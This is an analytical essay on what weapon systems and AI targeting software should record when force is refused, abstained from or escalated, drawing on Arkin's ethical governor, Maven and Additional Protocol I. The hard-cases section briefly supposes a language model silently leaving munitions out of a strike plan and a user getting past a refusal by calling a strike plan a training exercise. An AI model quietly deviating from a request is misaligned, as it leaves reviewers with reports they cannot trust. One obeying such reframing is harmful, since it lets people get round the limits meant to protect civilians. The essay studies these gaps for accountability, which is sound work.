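# Audit trails and denial records in autonomous weapon systems: what to log when force is refused or escalated

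## Refusal, escalation and logging in weapon systems: the background

Armed forces increasingly use software to find targets, to check proposed attacks against rules and, in some weapons, to fire. The same software can stop an attack or refer the decision to a person. Public debate about autonomous weapons has mostly concerned attacks that go ahead, with much less attention to those stopped by software or a person. There is little agreement on what records of stopped attacks should be kept or who may read them.

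A force request is a proposal, by a person or a machine, to apply force to a particular target. An assessment is the system's evaluation of that request (what the target is, who is nearby, which rules apply). A refusal is the system's decision not to carry out or support the request because it violates a rule or limit. An abstention is a decision not to proceed because the system is too uncertain to tell whether the request meets the rules. An escalation passes the request to a human, or to a more senior one. An override is a human's decision to go ahead despite a refusal. A denial record is the log entry for a refusal, abstention or escalation, including its final resolution.

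### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an armed drone circles over a road with orders to destroy enemy rocket launchers inside a marked area between noon and two o'clock. At ten past one, a long vehicle comes out of the trees.

1. Detect. Software separates objects from the background of the drone's video. If the vehicle scores below a threshold, the software drops it and nothing further happens. An operator watching the feed can dismiss it too. Nobody has proposed force yet, so there is no force request to refuse.
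2. Identify. The software compares the vehicle with a target profile, a description of what the drone should look for. People write that profile beforehand. A poor match ends the matter, and so does an operator who looks at the picture and sees a lorry carrying drainpipes.
3. Assess. A good match becomes a force request, and the software checks it against the limits. A clinic stands 150 metres away. If the orders forbid strikes within 200 metres of a medical building, the software refuses. If smoke hides the clinic and the software cannot measure the distance, it abstains. Some orders leave such cases to a senior officer, and then it escalates.
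4. Authorise. A person with the authority to do so approves the request, turns it down or sends it up the chain. An autonomous weapon has no such person at this point: a commander gave permission earlier, for a class of targets, on activating it.
5. Fire. A stop is still possible. A safety interlock can block the release, and an operator with a data link can call off some missiles in flight.
6. Assess damage. Sensors or analysts judge whether the launcher is out of action. If it is not, a second shot is a new force request and goes back to the assessment. A "no" here means no second shot.

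Actual procedures vary widely around this outline. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study of the duty to verify targets, compares two extremes. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, runs from search through threat evaluation and firing to kill assessment with no operator input during the engagement. NATO's procedure for planned attacks has six phases, and a target already known to be in the area needs formal approval before anyone engages it. Sari describes target selection in military doctrine as progressively narrowing a pool of candidates until some are approved. On that description, most of targeting consists of discarding candidates, and a system that recorded every discarded candidate as a refusal would make it hard to find the few records that anyone needs to read.

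### The rules behind a "no"

Three principles of the law of armed conflict bear on the assessment.

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilian property or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not strike a military target if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
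- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the duty of precaution, which sometimes requires stopping an attack. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the duty to verify targets is also customary law, as Sari notes.

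Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They are often stricter than the law. The 200-metre limit around the clinic is one such rule, and a strike at 150 metres might have been lawful. A record that the drone refused therefore does not mean that the strike would have been a crime.

Lawyers disagree about when target verification must be complete. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), on Sari's reading, suggests that operators must finish verifying before they launch an autonomous weapon, and it holds that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Sari argues that this cannot work for a weapon that searches for its target. He divides verification into four elements: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and identifying the individual object. The duty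 to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so it cannot be fulfilled until a person or machine has found that object. The proportionality assessment cannot be completed before then either, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

The dispute affects why the machine's records matter. If Sari is right, part of a legally required check takes place inside the machine, perhaps hours after a person was last involved, and the evidence of how that part went is whatever the machine stored. If the ICRC is right, the stored data is still useful because a refusal after launch may show that the human check before launch missed something.

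### Three kinds of system

Definitions usually start from a US Department of Defense (DoD) policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one that outsiders can read. It may no longer be in force, since an unpublished revision is possible. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

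The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under the directive even if a human can veto its use of force.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may track, identify and rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the missile by itself. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on what counts as a specific target group, a term the 2023 version of the directive defined for the first time. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A drone that an operator sends against four tanks in one tree line is therefore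 semi-autonomous, while the same drone with orders to hit any tank of that model within ten kilometres is autonomous. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated edition of the directive. He also points out that some weapons, including the Patriot air-defence system, have modes with different levels of autonomy. A record that names only the weapon therefore does not show whether an operator or the system was choosing the targets.

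Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves fire. The directive does not define them, and it excludes systems that are not weapons. The distinction matters in law because an autonomous weapon falls under the rules on weapons, while software that only informs a human decision is, as Sari explains, a different kind of thing. A CSIS paper proposes redrawing this line so that any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention counts as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits in a munition or commands one from a headquarters. The proposal would not cover software that only recommends, but the practical difference is small if the people reading the recommendations approve them all. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that time pressure and habitual trust in machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping.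 A "no" from decision-support software is also the hardest to notice, because it may be only a vehicle that never appears on a list.

One paragraph of the directive comes close to addressing refusal. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within time, area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". In the terms above, terminating is a refusal or an abstention and obtaining input is an escalation, though the directive uses none of these words. Scharre notes that the 2012 version had only the time limit. The paragraph does not require the weapon to record that it stopped.

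Use of these systems in late 2026 varies by type. Defensive guns that fire by themselves are old and well documented. Sari counts more than twenty states besides the United States that have adopted one of them, Phalanx. Decision-support software is also in regular use. The Pentagon made one such product, the Maven Smart System, a formal program in March 2026, and CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. The evidence on attack weapons that choose their own targets is much weaker. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy on board, but later in the same paper it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The second claim is best treated as unconfirmed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. A Pentagon official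 told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but this is the department's own account. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says only that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) within such weapons. Plans go further than present use. The unpublished April doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new US command for autonomous warfare is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

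### Logs, audit trails and explanations

People use these three words loosely, and the differences matter once something has gone wrong.

A log stores raw events, usually with their times. For the drone over the road, it might have a line at 13:10:42 giving the vehicle a score of 0.91 as a launcher, a line one second later giving a distance of 150 metres, and another showing that the weapon release stayed locked. Even if every line is accurate, the log can still be useless because nothing ties the lines to one force request or shows which limit the distance failed to meet.

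An audit trail is the ordered set of records from which a reviewer can reconstruct what the system and its users did. Building one means joining logs from the drone, the operator's console and the server that supplied the target profile that morning. Trails tend to fail because the order of events is unclear. Suppose that in another engagement the operator approved a strike at almost the same moment as the console showed a warning about the clinic. If the clocks used to record the two events differ by four seconds, a reviewer cannot tell from the trail whether the operator ignored the warning or never saw it.

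An explanation gives the reason for a decision, such as "clinic within 200 metres". Software that checks a fixed rule can produce one directly, because the failed rule is the reason. A neural network that gave the vehicle a low score has no failed rule to report, so any explanation has to come from later analysis or a second program, and either may be wrong. A careful reviewer therefore tests the explanation against the audit trail. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but a system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

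Even basic monitoring is uncertain in practice. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage, but officials who do not know whether a system will be monitored are unlikely to have decided what it should log.

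A strike leaves a crater and a report for investigators to start from, whereas a refusal leaves nothing unless the system records it. The directive's glossary counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, and adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A drone that wrongly holds fire has therefore failed too, and the launcher it spared may go on to shell a town. If the drone was right to hold fire, it may have spared a clinic. In both cases it lands with its missile unfired, so investigators need a record of the refusal.

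## Which events count as a refusal or an escalation

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to rules, such as a jammed missile, and reviewers learn little from a log that mixes such events with refusals. In the earlier example of the drone ordered to destroy rocket launchers, eight things other than a plain approval can happen to a force request.

| Outcome | Example | Denial record? |
|---|---|---|
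| Refusal | The launcher stands 150 metres from a clinic and the orders require 200. | Yes |
| Abstention | Smoke hides the clinic, so the software cannot measure the distance. | Yes |
| Technical inability | An officer approves the strike, but the missile release jams. | No, a fault log is enough |
| Hold | The drone waits two minutes for a friendly aircraft to leave the area. | Only if the request ends without a shot |
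| Escalation | The orders reserve strikes near clinics for a colonel, and the software sends her the request. | Yes |
| Expired escalation | The launcher drives off before the colonel answers. | Yes, as the last entry in the escalation's record |
| Human veto | The software finds no problem, but the operator sees children beside the vehicle and says no. | No, but it belongs in the audit trail |
| Override | The software refuses and the operator orders the strike anyway. | Yes, in the record of the refusal |

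The definition of a denial record already covers refusals, abstentions and escalations. The other answers are inferences from what a reviewer would need.

Refusal and abstention overlap when the orders require certainty ("do not fire unless the distance is known"). A workable test, however the orders are worded, is to count the event as a refusal if the system had a usable value for the fact the rule depends on, and as an abstention if it did not. The difference matters afterwards because repeated refusals may indicate a problem with the rule, and repeated abstentions one with the sensors or the confidence threshold.

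A hold needs a stated condition for resuming. Otherwise a system could hold indefinitely, and so refuse without ever creating a record.

When an escalation expires without an answer, some systems treat it as a refusal, while others count down and fire unless somebody objects. If the system fires, the record should show that nobody responded, not that somebody approved the strike. The time allowed for an answer also matters. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026), a working paper from an advocacy group, cites research that puts simple human reactions at roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds and decisions about lethal force at up to several seconds. Defensive guns such as Phalanx finish their whole sequence within seconds. A request that gives an officer one second to answer is a notification, even if it is logged as an escalation.

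Other writers use these words differently. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, speaks of a negative override (a button that stops the robot from shooting) and a positive override (the human insists on shooting). Only the positive one counts as an override here, and the negative one is a veto. Nardacci uses "escalation" both for passing an ambiguous case to a human and for an encounter turning more violent. Anyone merging logs from two suppliers has to check for such differences first.

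### The ethical governor

In 2009, Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan published an early and unusually detailed design for a machine that can refuse to use force, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

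1. Encode the rules. People write each rule as a constraint, with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), an on/off flag, a description in plain English and a logical formula. The formula protecting cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Rules for a single mission go into short-term memory.
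2. Gather evidence. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor turns sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone. Each identification also carries a certainty score, which must clear a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. Check the prohibitions. One that applies is enough to stop the attack.
4. Check the obligations. Even with no prohibition in the way, the governor permits lethal force only if at least one active obligation calls for it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
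5. Look for a proportionate shot. The governor searches through weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least other damage. A table sets the tolerable damage. On a five-point scale of military necessity, a target rated 2 justifies only low collateral damage, while a 3 justifies medium. The designers describe these values as hypothetical.
6. Suppress or permit. If any check fails, a message goes to a gate in front of the weapon controls, which blocks the shot, and the drone resumes its mission. The governor tells the planning software which constraints failed and alerts the operator to the possible violation.

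The design specifies these messages but no stored log. Its pseudocode is also less thorough than the description, and gives the instruction "Report and replan" only when a prohibition is broken. If no obligation exists, the drone carries on. The pseudocode has no separate branch for identifications that are too uncertain, only a general status report at the end of each pass. An abstention would therefore leave much less information than a refusal. The governor also recomputes its evidence each time it receives a proposed action, so the evidence for a refusal could be lost almost at once unless another component copied it.

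A companion component, the responsibility advisor, handles overrides. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) present a prototype for the stage before a mission, but the override interface was then only a concept. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the advisor would show the operator why the robot refused, and that two people would have to sign off before it could fire. Military lawyers would then receive a message for review. His account does not mention such a message when the operator accepts the refusal.

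The designers also use the constraint's on/off flag to mark operator overrides, which creates another problem for a log. The governor ignores a constraint that someone has switched off, so after an override it would check the strike again and find no violation. A log that recorded only the final check would look like the log of an ordinary approval.

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. They tested the governor by setting the control software to attack every enemy it identified.

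In the first scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery inside a permitted zone. The governor determines that they are enemies in the zone, but also that they are close to a cultural landmark. The prohibition applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports which constraint blocked it.

In the second, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and an obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for a release point. It rejects one that would damage the hospital and settles on one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. Under the definitions above, this run contains no refusal, because the governor accepted the request to attack and rejected only some ways of carrying it out. An investigator looking into any deaths in the taxi would still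 want to see the rejected options.

These two staged scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are correct, but they cannot give an error rate. The designers assumed accurate target identification, which they called a major assumption. If the governor misidentified mourners as soldiers or failed to detect the cemetery, it would apply its rules correctly to false information.

Military use of the governor is unconfirmed. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it would ever use the system. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics site, he described a later "intervening" governor for health care. Proposals to check a machine's actions against encoded law continue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI agents, which it defines to include autonomous weapons,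 and evaluating their acts against machine-readable legal instruments as they occur.

### Whose decision a refusal is

Arkin's design treats refusal as an aid to lawful conduct. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the Center for War Studies in Denmark, Arthur Holland Michel doubts that refusal has this effect. He defines refusal broadly, as a system rejecting an instruction or deviating from it to serve a higher goal. He observes that many people have unknowingly endorsed such refusal by calling for failsafes and self-destruct features. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon able to refuse would be less objectionable.

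Holland Michel distinguishes between preventing people from breaking the law and enabling them to comply with it. Compliance requires agency: the person must be able to break the law and deliberately follow it. Suppose an operator orders a strike beside a crowded market and the weapon refuses. The people in the market live, but not because the operator chose to spare them. The operator has not complied with the law, but has not broken it either, because no strike took place. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing". He thinks the problem grows as designers tie refusals more closely to legal rules, because users then have less opportunity to comply. He accepts that the practical consequences may be the same as those of deliberate compliance.

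The best reply is that other people made relevant choices earlier. The duty of precaution also binds those who plan an attack. A commander who orders drones to be set to refuse any strike within 200 metres of a clinic has chosen to spare clinics, and a refusal carries out that choice. Armies already work this way with people. When a superior stops a subordinate's unlawful strike, the army has complied with the law even though the subordinate showed no restraint.

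That reply fails if a supplier wrote the limit without the commander's knowledge, because then nobody in the chain of command chose it. It also does not excuse the operator, who may stop looking for mistakes if the machine is relied on to catch them. "Neither complied nor broken" is too generous when an operator knowingly orders an attack on civilians. The operator may be guilty of a crime even if the weapon refuses, since the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers attempts that fail for reasons independent of the person's intentions.

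A denial record should therefore list separately who made the request, who set the limit that stopped it, who activated the weapon with that limit in place, and who decided what to do next. Writing "Operator declined to strike" would wrongly attribute the restraint to the operator, and writing only "System declined" would omit the people who decided what the system should decline.

### Hard cases

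Humans cannot decide whether to shoot an object that software filters out before anyone sees it. This is an exception to Admiral Brad Cooper's statement, posted on X in March 2026 and quoted at the head of a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, that humans will always make final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in the Pentagon's main targeting software, vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite imagery with yellow boxes, which analysts validate. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft and order a strike. If the software draws no box around a vehicle, quite possibly nobody has decided anything about it.

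Most such cases need no denial record, because nobody proposed force. The exception is a filter that applies a rule on the use of force. If the software recognises the launcher with high confidence but leaves it off the list because it is in a no-strike zone, that omission is in substance a refusal. The test is whether the software would have listed the vehicle if the rule had not existed. Without this test, a developer could move every rule into the filter and deliver a system that never records a refusal.

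Nardacci describes a hypothetical case in which a surveillance drone's classifier has no category for surrender. It labels a man with raised hands as still present in the threat zone, and the operator approves the strike. The software neither refuses nor escalates, because its designers left out the category that would have made it do so. No rule about logging refusals can catch this, so a reviewer would have to find it in the video.

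Language models can help Maven's analysts develop courses of action, according to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS. If a planner asks for a plan to strike a particular bridge and the model declines, it has refused to support a force request, even if the limit came from its training and not from the rules of engagement. A general question about how bombs differ is not a force request, because it involves no particular target. A model might also produce a strike plan but leave out the munitions. Holland Michel's definition would count this as a deviation from the instruction, but the log will not show it unless something compares the answer with the request. The contract with the model's supplier may determine who holds that log.

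When a weapon loses its radio link and returns to base, the right label depends on the state of any force request when the link failed, so the log has to record that state. If no request was open, the return is a navigation event. If a request was waiting for the operator's answer, the event is an expired escalation. If the operator had approved the strike but the orders forbid firing without a working link, the event is a refusal. If the release command itself had to travel over the link, the weapon could not have fired, so the event is a technical inability.

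The last case is a request that someone revises until it passes. In the ethical governor's damage table, an attack likely to cause medium collateral damage fails if the target's military necessity is rated 2 and passes if it is rated 3. Anyone who can edit that rating can turn a refusal into an approval without using the override. A user of a language model might get the same effect by calling a strike plan a training exercise.

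Some of these changes are legitimate. If new intelligence shows that the convoy is carrying missiles, the higher rating is a correction and the second request should get a fresh assessment. If only the rating changed, the second request is in effect an override and should be recorded as one. Software cannot reliably tell the two apart, but it can link successive requests against the same target and keep both versions so that a reviewer can check what changed.

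### How many dismissals to log

These tests still leave a very large number of dismissed objects. The figure that dominates discussion of how many, 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, is a goal and the name of an exercise, though it is often mistaken for a measured rate. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in June 2023 to check that its data was ready. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the corps uses the same name for check-ups on its AI. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed Maven, reports that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions both to choose and to dismiss targets. In a speech as head of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, Whitworth likewise presented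 the figure as a "new vision" for units (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025).

Later accounts present the hope as an existing capability. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that monitors civilian harm, refers to Whitworth's speech but states that Maven can already make 1,000 decisions an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports second-hand that Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. That may be a newer claim, but it concerns recommendations rather than decisions, and neither version comes with a measurement.

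Figures for actual strikes are much lower. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that US forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran, or about 340 a day and 14 an hour. Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, puts the pace after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day. If units made 1,000 decisions an hour around the clock, they would make 24,000 a day, and 340 strikes would be about 1.4 per cent of them. Nearly all the rest would be dismissals, although one target may account for several decisions. Earlier in the process the numbers are larger still, and Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day at his agency.

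The main advantage of logging every dismissed track is that the log would include the cases a filter removes. But if one day's log held a million dismissals, spending one minute on each would take reviewers about 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Computers could search the log faster if someone knew what to search for. Besides the cost of storage, the log would also be a huge archive of the movements of civilians who had nothing to do with the fighting.

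Logging only formal requests for force is far easier. Probasco describes how Maven supports a strike request as it moves up the chain of command for approval, so the software already handles a distinct event that could start a record. But this log would miss some refusals, because operators learn which requests fail and stop making them, and developers can move rules into the filter. A list of requests alone would also omit the software's part in them. Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson said there was no indication of AI use, but also that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those an official had described as AI-assisted. If the command cannot establish this for a strike that killed someone, it probably cannot do so for a strike that never happened.

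The third option, logging formal requests in full and sampling the other dismissals, is the best of the three, on two conditions. Any dismissal that results from a rule on the use of force, as in the no-strike zone, should count as a formal request. The software should also select dismissals for the sample at random as they occur, so the unit cannot choose which cases reviewers see.

Suppose the system keeps 1 per cent of 24,000 daily dismissals, or 240. If a fraction p of dismissals is wrong, a sample of n has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one wrong dismissal. If 1 in 100 dismissals is wrong, one day's sample has a 91 per cent chance of including an error. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 21 per cent for one day's sample and 81 per cent for a week's. Reviewers would still have to recognise the error.

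Sampling is good at finding recurring faults but will rarely help explain a particular incident, because any given wrong dismissal has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. A temporary buffer of all dismissals would help if the unit is required to preserve the buffer's contents after an incident and the incident comes to light before the system overwrites them.

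## Whether force that was not used must leave a record

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command had used computer vision to help find its targets. The Pentagon eventually accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. The Air Force chief of staff sent al-Rawi's brother a letter of condolence, which did not explain how the strike had come about.

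Central Command gave Airwars and The Independent, a British newspaper, two answers that are hard to reconcile. Its spokesperson first cited a "comprehensive internal investigation" and said there was no indication of AI use, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The answers could both be true if the investigators never looked for signs of AI use. That is plausible, since Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. If so, the first answer is nearly worthless as evidence about AI use, however thorough the investigation was in other respects.

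The same gap would hide any refusal that came before this strike, though the case is not an example of a missing denial record, because the strike took place. Nothing suggests that software rejected the parked car as a target before somebody approved it, but if the command's second answer is right, nobody there could now check.

### The argument for a record

Four premises make up the argument for denial records:

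1. Those who use force must be able to account for it.
2. Deciding not to use force is part of that conduct.
3. Nobody can reliably reconstruct such a decision later without a record made at the time.
4. The benefits of the record exceed its costs.

If all four are true, armed forces should keep denial records. The argument is an inference from general ideas about accountability, not a summary of existing law, and each step is open to dispute.

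To account for an act is to be able to tell someone entitled to ask what happened, on whose authority and why. The first premise requires only the ability to explain. An officer could fairly object to a duty to explain every act, because armies answer for harm rather than activity. Nobody asks an artillery battery to justify each shell unless one lands in the wrong place, and a unit that had to explain everything it did would have time for little else. But on the night of the strikes nobody knew which of the 85 targets would lead to a letter of condolence, so the information had to exist for all of them. The premise also leaves open who is entitled to ask. An inspector with a security clearance may be enough, so the need for secrecy justifies limiting who can read the record but not going without one.

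The claim that not using force is part of the same conduct is harder to defend, but a narrower version is defensible. Not firing becomes conduct to account for once somebody has requested force against a particular target and a person or machine has stopped it. Without that limit, the duty to keep records would be far too broad, because soldiers spend almost all their time not firing. A sentry who watched a road for eight hours would have to record that he did not shoot each person who walked along it.

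Police in England and Wales follow a similar rule. An officer who draws a Taser or aims it at somebody has to report a use of force, even without firing. A record is more necessary for drones, because the person facing a Taser knows what happened and can complain. A lorry driver under a drone never learns that software assessed him as a target, so no outside complaint will start an inquiry.

A confidence threshold set too high can hold back every drone that runs the same software, whereas an overcautious sentry affects only one road. Each crew may attribute the refusals it sees to bad luck.

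An analyst can reconstruct a refusal afterwards by rerunning the assessment, provided the software always gives the same output for the same input and the unit has kept the video, the software version and the settings. This is a reason not to insist on one form of record. But the material the unit kept is itself a record made at the time, though a bulky one. The analyst also needs to know which minute of which flight to rerun, and the rerun will not show what the operator saw or whether he asked anyone for advice.

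Memory is a poor substitute for a record. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each AI-recommended target and dealt with dozens a day. Few people could recall one of those decisions a month later, and a target that nobody struck would be among the easiest to forget.

The third premise is weakest for attacks that staff plan over several days, because formal approval procedures tend to produce minutes, emails and legal advice. An investigator could often use these to work out why a commander decided not to attack a target. The premise is strongest when a machine decides in a fraction of a second, with no person involved, not to use force.

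### Liability, timidity and blame

Software can record that force was not used without taking any of the operator's time, and a text entry needs little storage compared with video. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does something similar with a standard notice for AI-generated products, Airwars reports, although it is unclear whether the notice stays with a target until somebody decides on a strike. Records of unused force can help a military find faulty sensors and badly written rules, and show that a commander who held fire had a reason. The serious drawbacks are for the people named in the records.

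A military lawyer would probably raise liability first. If the software refuses, the operator overrides it and civilians die, the denial record is strong evidence that the operator was warned. Without the record, a prosecutor would have to rely on testimony. Even operators who act lawfully have reason to fear the record, because a lawful override can look terrible in hindsight.

A better reply is that a good record also preserves what the officer knew. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who relies on that standard needs evidence of what that information was. Suppose the drone refused to strike near the clinic, but a patrol had just reported that the clinic was empty. A record of the refusal alone would count against the officer, but adding the patrol's report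 would protect them.

The liability objection succeeds against voluntary record-keeping. A unit that keeps denial records gives prosecutors and journalists more material than a unit that keeps none, so a conscientious commander who keeps them when others do not is at a disadvantage. Only a rule that binds every unit would remove that disadvantage.

Records could also make operators timid. An operator who knows that a lawyer will review any override may accept a refusal he believes to be wrong, leaving the launcher free to fire on a town. The danger is greatest if the system reports overrides but not accepted refusals, as in Arkin's description of the ethical governor, because then only overrides lead to questions. Recording both reduces the incentive to accept, since reviewers can also see wrongly accepted refusals, but does not remove it, because a wrong override may end in a trial and a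 wrongly accepted refusal rarely will. Commanders might also loosen the limits so that the system refuses less often. No public study appears to have measured how denial records affect weapon operators, so the size of these effects is a guess.

Junior staff have a further reason to worry, because a log records the click of the person at the console much better than it records a general's pressure for more strikes, a supplier's choice of threshold or a staff officer's outdated map. A reviewer will find the junior person's mistake first and may stop there. Unclear lines of responsibility make this more likely. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon has enough senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

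The remedy is to record the people who set the limits as well as the operator. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would go further. It would make the highest-ranking officer with command authority over a system accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require records of that officer's actions. The operator would then not be the only person on record, but an officer senior enough to answer for every engagement by a type of weapon may know little about any of them. Having no record would not protect the operator either, because an inquiry would then depend on competing recollections, and a senior officer's are likely to carry more weight than an operator's.

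For formal force requests, the duty to keep a record therefore seems to do more good than harm if it applies to every unit and covers accepted refusals as well as overrides. If it covers only overrides, the objection about timidity is strong enough to leave this in doubt.

### The law of war and the strike that did not happen

The law of armed conflict supports treating restraint as conduct, because a force must sometimes decide not to strike in order to obey it. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack not to launch it if they expect excessive civilian harm. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

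Neither clause requires anyone to record that decision, and the attacker fulfils the duty by calling off the strike. A mistaken refusal does not breach Article 57, which restricts attacks but creates no duty to carry one out. The second premise therefore has firm legal support when the strike would have been unlawful, but when it would have been lawful, the case for accountability rests on military and moral grounds.

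Because of the words "if it becomes apparent", denial records are useful when somebody overrides a refusal. Suppose the drone's console shows "clinic within 200 metres" and the operator fires anyway. The message helps to prove what had become apparent to the operator, and when. It does not prove that the strike was unlawful, because the 200-metre limit comes from the orders rather than the law. Unlike the clause on planning, the clause on cancelling attacks does not name the people it binds, so it is most naturally read as covering the operator as well as the commander.

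Command responsibility, the rule that superiors can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, goes further. Under Article 86(2) of the Protocol, superiors may be responsible if they knew that a subordinate "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, or should have concluded this from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 87 adds duties to prevent and report breaches. If an operator asks three times in a week to strike a working clinic that has done nothing to lose its protection, and the software refuses each time, the denial records are a warning that he may commit a breach. A commander who receives them has to act, even though no one has been harmed.

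Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I creates an awkward incentive. A commander who never receives information pointing to a subordinate's breach is safer from liability than one who does, so a unit may protect its superiors by not keeping denial records. The Rome Statute narrows that protection by covering military commanders who, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes. Both treaties still require wrongdoing by the subordinate before the superior is liable. If a weapon system rejects an operator's order to attack civilians, the operator may have committed an attempted crime, but it is much less settled whether his commander can be liable for it. The United States is not a party to either treaty.

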